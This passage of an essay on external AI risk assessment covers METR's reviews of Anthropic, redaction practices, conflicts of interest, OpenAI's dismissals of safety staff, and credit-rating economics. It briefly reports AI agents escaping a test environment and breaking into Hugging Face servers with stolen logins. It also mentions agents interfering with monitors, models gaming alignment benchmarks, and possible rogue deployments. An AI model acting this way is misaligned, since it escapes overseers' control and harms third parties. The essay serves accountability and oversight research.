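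Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), published on 14 August, repeated Anthropic's statement that research was going significantly faster but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. That wording fits a speedup of 1.2 times as well as one of 1.95. A careful reader might have estimated about 1.5 and thought a figure above two unlikely. After reading the private text, the same reader would have estimated about 1.9, with a real chance of more. Even people close to the subject could have started from a low estimate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

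Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It privately considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low, so it had some reason to round down. Its August statement also compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's November headline compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the rate without AI would now be about 1.2, so AI speeds up the work by a factor of roughly 1.6. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping in the earlier period. METR's result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's public sentence was false.

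The sentence was still less informative than it needed to be. Anthropic could have written "probably a little under two, and possibly more" without describing any research method. In November it let METR publish the figure of 1.97, calculated from an indicator in the private report, so by then it evidently did not consider such a number too sensitive. It may have considered it too sensitive in August, but nobody has explained what changed.

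The difference mattered because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further after reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, and said it looked as if Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Someone who knew only the public August text would have had little reason to suspect this until November, although Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

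### When the assessor changes the company's text

An assessor that reviews a company's own report can press the company to correct it. Anthropic tried this arrangement in 2025 with a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model would deliberately undermine the people using or overseeing it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could check whether the redactions removed anything important. Both the report and the review changed during the process.

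The procedure was more visible the following spring, when METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version. Each had an appendix describing the process and the differences between the two reviews. METR thought the February version generally presented its evidence clearly, but it made substantive criticisms and expected Anthropic to change the public text. Anthropic had also shown METR five passages that it was withholding from the public.

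Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what METR and Anthropic each contributed. If METR had published only the later one, it would have covered a report that already reflected METR's advice, and Anthropic's first attempt would have looked better than it was. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its text, and METR for catching the problem.

In May, METR used the same approach for a much harsher review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found "significant issues" with a survey that Anthropic had used to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR further objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial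 acceleration before full automation, which is close to what METR reported finding in November.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect METR's updated review, but advised readers to consult its original review, which addressed the first version of the report.

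These reviews also showed that redaction notices do not cover evidence a company leaves out by summarising it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February section contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked for comment. Yet it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic summarised this evidence and omitted the details, and METR did not review whether the omissions were appropriate. A reader of the summary could hardly have discovered that one "no" in the survey was really a blank.

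After the 2025 pilot, METR said its review practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them. The company that made the corrections in 2026 had supplied the underlying material and was willing to revise its text. An assessor cannot count on a developer to do either.

### The British committee's request

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November report. Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

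Anthropic replied on the last day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic could provide neither the full report nor the omitted information. White's reason for all the redactions was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious.

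Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that they could still be shown privately to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument about confidentiality is sound. White's reason justifies not publishing the material, but it doesn't justify keeping it from legislators who would read it under suitable controls. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a committee of politicians has no contract with the company and may not be used to guarding technical secrets. Those are reasons to negotiate the conditions of access, perhaps by letting a few members read the report on Anthropic's premises without taking copies.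 White's first letter offered no such arrangement, although Byrne had not yet proposed a confidential one.

The US Congress is another possible reader besides Parliament. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but he wanted Congress to see the full version and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A legislature would be more independent than the board committee that will receive Transluce's findings on OpenAI, because it isn't part of the organisation being assessed. It would probably need technical help, since METR's own specialists found much of the evidence ambiguous.

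### How far to trust a conclusion without its evidence

A conclusion with hidden evidence is best treated as expert testimony. It can be very valuable, but readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to rely on the expert's competence and independence. METR disclosed some reasons for caution about its independence. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

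When an assessor discloses the conditions it worked under, readers have to take less on faith. METR stated that its table and notes describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions. If that is right, readers know which parts of the argument rest on redacted material. They still can't tell whether METR interpreted that material well, which only another qualified reader with access to it could judge.

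So far Anthropic is the only other party known to have seen all of it, and it broadly agrees with METR. This agreement makes it unlikely that METR badly misread the company's data in a way that hurt the company. It is weaker evidence that the findings are right, because Anthropic may benefit from a reputation for fast progress, and its chief executive has been citing that progress in a campaign for new laws. METR and Anthropic could also have made the same mistake, since they discussed the same ambiguous evidence for eleven weeks.

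Some of these claims therefore deserve more trust than others. A reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on benchmarks, since METR published an index and every alternative analysis gave a figure above one. "About twice as fast" is a reasonable central guess, but the range is wide enough to matter. The claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no bottleneck stands in its way deserve less confidence, because the best evidence for testing them is missing. News coverage tends to omit these differences. In summarizing the Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said development was around twice as fast as a year earlier but did not mention that the finding concerned well-specified tasks.

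Reassuring conclusions need more public evidence than adverse ones. In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, again after reading private material. When an adverse finding is published, the company has at least had a chance to argue against it, but a company has little reason to challenge a finding in its favour. It also has good reason to publish the evidence for a favourable finding where it safely can, so if the public case for low risk looks weak, the redacted material may not make it much stronger.

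## Pressure on the people who assess

A company that wants a passage cut from a report has to ask, and the assessor can refuse or tell readers about the request. But an assessor who hopes to work with the company again may soften the draft before the company sees it, leaving no request to disclose. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 after its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the best-documented case, because METR described its own concessions.

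### METR's concessions in its pilot

The four companies had less formal power over this report than AI developers had over METR's earliest work. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard those tests as audits. In the 2026 pilot, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication but did not need their approval to publish it. It made minor corrections in response and added some information.

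The companies still had informal influence. METR wrote in a footnote to the executive summary that it depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR let companies leave without public notice, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

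The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing text was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a flag. As a hypothetical example, a draft might say that a company's agents interfered with a monitor 14 times in a month, while the published version says only that they "sometimes" did so. METR's conclusion would be the same, so its rule wouldn't require it to flag the change, but many readers would imagine something milder than 14 incidents.

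METR says the unflattering claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims anyway, but an assessor may apply the rule more strictly to criticism than to praise. Suppose a draft contains ten minor compliments and ten minor criticisms, each based on a single interview. If the assessor cuts two of the compliments and eight of the criticisms, readers see eight compliments and two criticisms, and the assessor can defend every cut. METR doesn't say in its footnote whether it held favourable claims to the same standard.

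Choices like these come up often in AI risk assessment because there are few agreed methods to settle them. Cotra gives the example of the alignment benchmarks that companies report, where it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. An assessor could reasonably describe a good score as encouraging or as almost worthless. The assessor can then choose the encouraging description out of a wish to stay on good terms with the company, without noticing that this is the reason.

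Avoiding comparisons helps the weakest company most. If readers can't tell which of four developers has the worst monitoring, that developer is under little public pressure to improve it. But METR's choice to avoid comparisons was reasonable for a first attempt, because a company that expected to rank last might well have refused to take part, and METR would then have learned nothing about it.

METR wrote that it stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". The main finding supports this, because an assessor anxious to please the companies would be unlikely to report that their agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. METR also published its harsh review of Anthropic's February risk report in the same month. So the concessions probably made the Frontier Risk Report less vivid and less specific without changing its main conclusions. Outsiders can't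 confirm this, because they haven't seen what METR left out.

In its June progress report, METR called the work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may be true despite the footnote, because earlier assessors had less access and editorial freedom. But someone who read only the progress report would not have learned how much METR had conceded to do the assessment.

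One reader commented under the Substack version of the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was fair in the spring, but companies now need evaluators more, because those that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted in October. METR's terms have also improved. In its November work on Anthropic, it had the right to disclose redactions. But a company can honour the pledge by working with another evaluator, so METR still has reason to worry about seeming difficult to work with.

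### How a silent exit hides findings

Letting companies withdraw from the pilot without public disclosure was the METR concession that could distort the public record most. A company could withdraw at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information in the public report. METR had already written the company a private report by then, so the company could read METR's findings before deciding whether the public would learn that it had taken part.

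In an invented example, an assessor examines 100 companies and reaches adverse findings about 30 of them. Of those 30, 60% leave. Of the other 70, 10% leave, perhaps because they are short of staff or worried about leaks.

| Companies | Adverse finding | No adverse finding | Chance of an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 that stay | 12 | 63 | 16% |
| 25 that leave | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| All 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

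Someone who reads all the published reports will see adverse findings for 16% of the companies they cover, and may assume that is the rate across the industry. The true rate is almost twice as high, even though every published report is accurate. If the assessor named the companies that left, readers could correct for this, because they would know that each one had a 72% chance of an adverse finding.

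If another 100 companies with the same underlying rate of problems are never assessed, and the exits are kept secret, the public sees 125 companies without a report. An adverse finding exists for 18 of them, and an assessment would have produced one for another 30. The chance for any absent company is therefore 48 in 125, or 38%, which is not far above the 30% that a reader would have assumed without any information. Suspicion of the companies that left falls further as more companies go unassessed. If 900 companies had never taken part, the chance would be 31%.

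The economics of disclosure explains why secrecy matters so much. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that readers can infer a great deal from silence. Suppose every company has a verified safety grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest, all grades are equally common, and each company can choose whether to publish its grade. If readers assume that silent companies have the average grade of 3, every company with a 4 or a 5 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then have grades of 1 to 3, so readers lower their estimate to 2, and the companies with a 3 publish too. The estimate then drops to 1.5, the companies with a 2 publish, and readers can conclude that any company still silent has a 1.

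This reasoning works only if readers know that each company has a grade to publish. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that when some firms may have nothing to disclose, a firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them. Readers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people did not think badly enough of players who withheld their results.

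When a company leaves silently, readers don't know that there was anything to publish. METR's summary names the four companies that took part, but readers can't infer from it that no other company started and left. METR also couldn't routinely announce that no company had left, because the first report without that announcement would reveal an exit.

The option to leave may attract companies that would otherwise refuse to take part, and a company that leaves still has a private report it can use to fix its problems. A later exercise could keep much of this benefit by setting the deadline for leaving before companies see their results. They could still leave because of staffing or security, but not because of what the assessor had found. In the example, 10% of both groups would then leave, so 27 of the 90 remaining companies would have adverse findings and the published rate would be the true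 30%. The assessor could also name every participant at the start, though this would make nervous companies less likely to sign up.

### How independent METR is

According to the footnote, METR made the concessions because it needs good working relationships. Gyges argued in September that METR's ties to the industry go much further, and that an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

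Some of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosure, quoted by Gyges, that it has social ties to employees of AI companies and works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges points out that auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking, and that similar ties between managers of the audit firm and its client would also matter. Gyges challenged METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

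Gyges also traces financial and personal links between METR's funders and Anthropic. By this account, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and more recently METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the foundation had funded. Gyges suspects that the foundation and RAND had a tacit understanding that this money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

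METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also bans donations from employees of frontier developers, including donations made at their direction. It lists more than a dozen sources of donations, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. On this account, Anthropic does not pay for METR's verdicts. But the ban does not cover outside investors, so METR could follow it and still receive money indirectly from people who own part of Anthropic.

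Such a donor would have trouble influencing a particular report, because the pressure would have to pass from the foundation to RAND and then to METR, and somebody along the way might object or talk. Free tokens are a more direct link, because the company under assessment supplies them itself. Gyges thinks they are worth millions. METR says they are significant and that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing a company's tokens would make much of its other work more expensive. Accepting fees would create a different dependence, though Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay.

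METR's main safeguard is its policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. It also restricts what its staff may discuss. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and says the rules mainly address leaks in conversation and through infrastructure. Such rules are sensible for people who share a building with lab employees, but the levels also apply to information about METR's funding and its relationships with labs. METR may therefore be keeping private some of the facts a critic would need to judge its independence.

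In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's ban on company money largely meets the financial condition. METR's operational independence is more doubtful, since its embedded team works on Anthropic's hardware and needs Anthropic's permission to be there.

This revocable access is probably the most serious objection, though Gyges lists it last and considers it the least serious. An assessor with public funding and no friends at Anthropic would face the same difficulty if Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. METR's footnote also gives direct evidence that its need for good relations affected its decisions, while the effect of friendships and distant donors is still a guess.

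The record doesn't support Gyges's claim that METR was never meaningfully independent, since METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. But METR could still be easy to remove, even if it is honest.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor inside a company also depends on employees being willing to answer questions, and those employees have more to lose than the assessor does. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

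In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a large group of its AI agents got out of a test environment and, with stolen login details, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

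Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter that the three published on 8 October, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

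In the letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The site had published a story on the subject in September.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and did not connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

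Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be true. His managers may have objected to how he dealt with METR, and he may also have passed on something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI has not published the details that would settle this, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual dismissals. Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR, so the three dismissals may have different explanations.

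The effect on OpenAI's other staff doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissal. The researchers wrote that communications about it were making current employees "afraid to speak" up. If METR asked for the log of a monitor that failed, a frightened engineer who would otherwise have sent it the same afternoon might ask a lawyer first. The lawyer might suggest a short summary, which METR would get a week later. The final report would then contain less evidence, even though OpenAI had redacted nothing and may not have meant to withhold anything. METR might also ask for less, to avoid putting its contacts at risk. OpenAI could prevent much of this by giving employees who deal with assessors a written list of what they may share and the name of someone who can quickly approve the rest.

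The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, or to give outside assessors much less access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, and in November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Those agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, but no public evidence links the shortfall to the dismissals.

### A paper by an OpenAI director

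Three years earlier, Altman had objected to a judgement in a paper co-written by Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, was about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. One passage praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude model, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT had appeared to spur.

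Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, The New York Times reported. He considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. The New Yorker later reported that Altman had tried to get Toner off the board. Someone familiar with his view told the magazine that he acknowledged being "ham-fisted" in the attempt but denied trying to manipulate the other directors. Toner left that November, after the board had dismissed Altman and he had returned.

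A chief executive can reasonably ask directors to raise criticisms in the boardroom first, especially during an official investigation. But Toner sat on a nonprofit board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. The complaint, as the Times described it, was also that the paper damaged OpenAI and favoured a rival. Altman's objection mostly gave a director a reason to avoid the subject next time, whereas a factual error would have been a good reason to change the paper.

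### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to nonprofits that had criticised the company. The subpoenas sought documents for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them.

OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. The group had helped compile *The OpenAI Files*, a dossier critical of the company's leadership and governance. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had served the subpoena at his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill.

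Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk was behind his work, as did Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project.

The question about Musk was legitimate, because the court and the public would have good reason to know if a competitor had secretly paid for several apparently independent criticisms of OpenAI. But OpenAI could have limited its request to contracts, payments and messages involving Musk or his companies. Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill were much less relevant. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly about the demands that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his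 career by saying so.

A broad subpoena costs a large company little, but responding to it can occupy a small organisation for weeks, even one with nothing to hide. Johnston said that insurers had also refused to cover The Midas Project because of the dispute. A group that loses its insurance may hesitate to publish another critical report, even if it wins the dispute over the subpoena. This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to silence anyone, but a narrower request would have answered its question and burdened its critics less.

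### Terms of use

Researchers without an agreement with a company can still test its public models, as long as the company lets them keep their accounts. Most developers forbid users from bypassing safeguards or requesting dangerous material, but safety researchers often have to do both. To find out whether a model will write a convincing fraudulent email, a researcher has to ask it for one, and the company's automatic filters can't easily distinguish the researcher from a fraudster.

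*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that rules against misuse also deter good-faith testing, because researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Programmes that give selected researchers special access let the company choose who scrutinises it. Hundreds of people signed an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith research.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and hid the model's raw chain of thought from users. Wired reported that OpenAI then threatened to cut off access for people who tried to make the model reveal it. Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that rewarded people for finding flaws in AI systems, received one of these warnings and complained that it got in the way of his safety research.

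OpenAI said it had hidden its model's reasoning for several reasons, including user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training it to be presentable the way a model's answers are. The commercial concern was real, since a rival could use the raw reasoning to train its own model. But only outsiders OpenAI has chosen, such as METR and Transluce, can now check that reasoning for deception.

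Companies can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher from suspension, because criminals would make the same claim. They could register testers in advance, have a person review each suspension, and let testers appeal. Testers would still need the company's approval, but they could publish an adverse finding knowing that the company would have to give a reason for closing their account.

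## Choosing and paying the assessor: evidence from credit ratings

A company that can choose or pay its assessor may be able to influence the assessment without arguing over the draft. AI risk assessment is too new for anyone to measure how often this happens, but economists can compare decades of credit ratings with how the rated debt later performed.

### How borrowers came to pay for their grades

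A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, either in general or on a particular bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to repay, to D, for debt in default. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". Regulators bar some institutions from holding anything lower, and the capital that banks and insurers must set aside varies with the grade. A one-step change can therefore affect who may buy a bond and how much interest the borrower pays.

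Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) explains that this business depended on stopping subscribers from passing the ratings on. The agencies switched to charging borrowers (issuer-pays) in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying was spreading. Moody's made the change in 1970 and S&P in 1974, and investors can now read the ratings for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the debt for most deals, with a minimum of $67,500. Rating a $500 million bond could therefore cost up to $212,500.

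Investors want accurate credit ratings, but borrowers want high ones because they lower borrowing costs. This conflict was stronger for complex securities, because the issuer could see the proposed rating before the agency issued it, and the agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating.

### Shading and selection

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that knowingly gives too high a grade. In the model, good investments never default and bad ones sometimes do. The agency receives a private signal of an investment's quality, which is right more often than not. It then proposes a grade, and the issuer decides whether to buy it. After a bad signal, an honest grade earns the agency nothing if the issuer declines it, while a falsely good grade earns the fee but damages the agency's reputation if the investment defaults.

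In an invented example, an agency earns a $1 million fee by inflating a grade but loses $8 million in future business if the investment defaults. If investments that look bad to the agency default 10% of the time, an inflated grade costs it $0.8 million on average, which is less than the fee, so it profits from inflating. If they default 20% of the time, the average cost rises to $1.6 million and the agency does better by grading honestly. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated grades in a boom, when defaults are rarer and more investors take grades at face value. They also expect agencies to favour large and repeat customers.

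Ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast, but the issuer engages in ratings shopping by asking several agencies and showing investors only the forecasts it likes.

To calculate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose each grade equals the true grade plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. A single grade is then right on average. With two agencies, the higher grade equals the average of both plus half the gap between them. The gap averages 1.13s, so the higher grade overstates the true grade by about 0.56s on average. The table gives the average overstatement for different numbers of agencies, including two examples measured in steps of the rating scale (AA to AA+ is one step).

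| Agencies asked, best grade shown | Average overstatement | If s is half a step | If s is two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.58 | 2.33 |

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the bias emerged later because newer assets were more complex. In their account, which the last two columns illustrate, these assets were harder to value, so honest agencies disagreed more and issuers had a wider range of ratings to choose from.

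Investors could subtract the bias if they knew how many agencies an issuer had asked, but they usually didn't. Requiring two grades helps only partly, because an issuer that shows the best two of three still overstates the truth by 0.42s on average.

The remedy for inflated ratings depends on whether agencies shade their grades upward or issuers shop for the highest one. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, making issuers pay before they see the grade removes the agency's reason to shade it. Issuers can still shop unless every grade they request is made public.

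### What happened when S&P changed its payer

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and the two agencies often rated the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this overlap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P also began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's gave the same bond a higher grade than S&P did. Afterwards S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. Because the study compares two grades for the same bond, the change can't be explained by bonds becoming safer.

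S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

A later study of the same switch, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), interpreted the higher grades more favourably. It found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default, and that more optimistic grades predicted higher future profits. Issuers may tell an agency more when they pay it. On this reading, some of S&P's earlier grades had been too low because it had too little information.

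The finding about fees is more consistent with a conflict of interest than with better information. The finding about weaker borrowers is consistent with either, because private information is probably most useful when a company's public accounts look poor. The change of payer may well have made grades both more generous and better informed.

### More competition, easier grades

Policymakers have often hoped that competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by comparing ratings from Moody's and S&P across industries as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose much faster in some industries than in others.

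An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share was associated with a rise of 0.19 steps in the average company's rating from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, as if about one company in five had moved up a step. With stricter controls, the figure fell to about one in nine. The ratings also became less informative about default as Fitch's share grew. In one calculation, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

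Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn argue that an agency benefits less from a good reputation when it must share future business with a rival, so it does less to protect that reputation.

Competition plausibly inflates corporate ratings, but the evidence is unsettled. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no relation with ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, so the disagreement is partly about which correction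 works better.

### Adjustments to mortgage-era securities

The strongest evidence of inflated grades comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A CDO pools many debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. The rating agency's model estimates how large the top tranche can be and still deserve a AAA rating.

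Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and compared one leading agency's ratings with the results of its own model. The agency frequently went beyond its main model to allow larger AAA tranches. In a 2009 draft with the same title, they reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward. Among the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share averaged 42.6%, while the share the agency approved averaged 69.4%. The deals with the largest AAA shares under the model got almost no adjustment.

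Deals with larger adjustments suffered more severe downgrades. An analyst may have good reason to go beyond a model, such as knowing something it leaves out, but if these adjustments had reflected useful knowledge, the deals that received them should have held up better than the model predicted. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs also met only the agency's own default standard for AA. Allowing for both the adjustments and this shortfall, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight steps lower.

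A comparison within one agency also suggests that incentives influenced ratings. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) found that the department that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them later, which had different financial incentives. CDOs that the rating department had treated more favourably were more likely to be downgraded.

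Shopping and shading make opposite predictions about CDOs with two ratings. If agencies are honest and issuers shop, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one with a single AAA. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often than those with one. They also found that each agency moved towards the other's assumptions when those were more lenient. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically allowed 7% more than its own model did. In the reverse case, Moody's allowed 3.5% more.

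An earlier study, *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found the opposite. In it, Benmelech and Dlugosz reported that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggested that issuers had shopped for ratings. Their data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, so the later study is better evidence of how the deals turned out. But Griffin and colleagues also point out that agencies yield to this pressure because issuers can go elsewhere, so an issuer may get a milder rating merely by being able to shop.

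### What the agencies' own staff wrote

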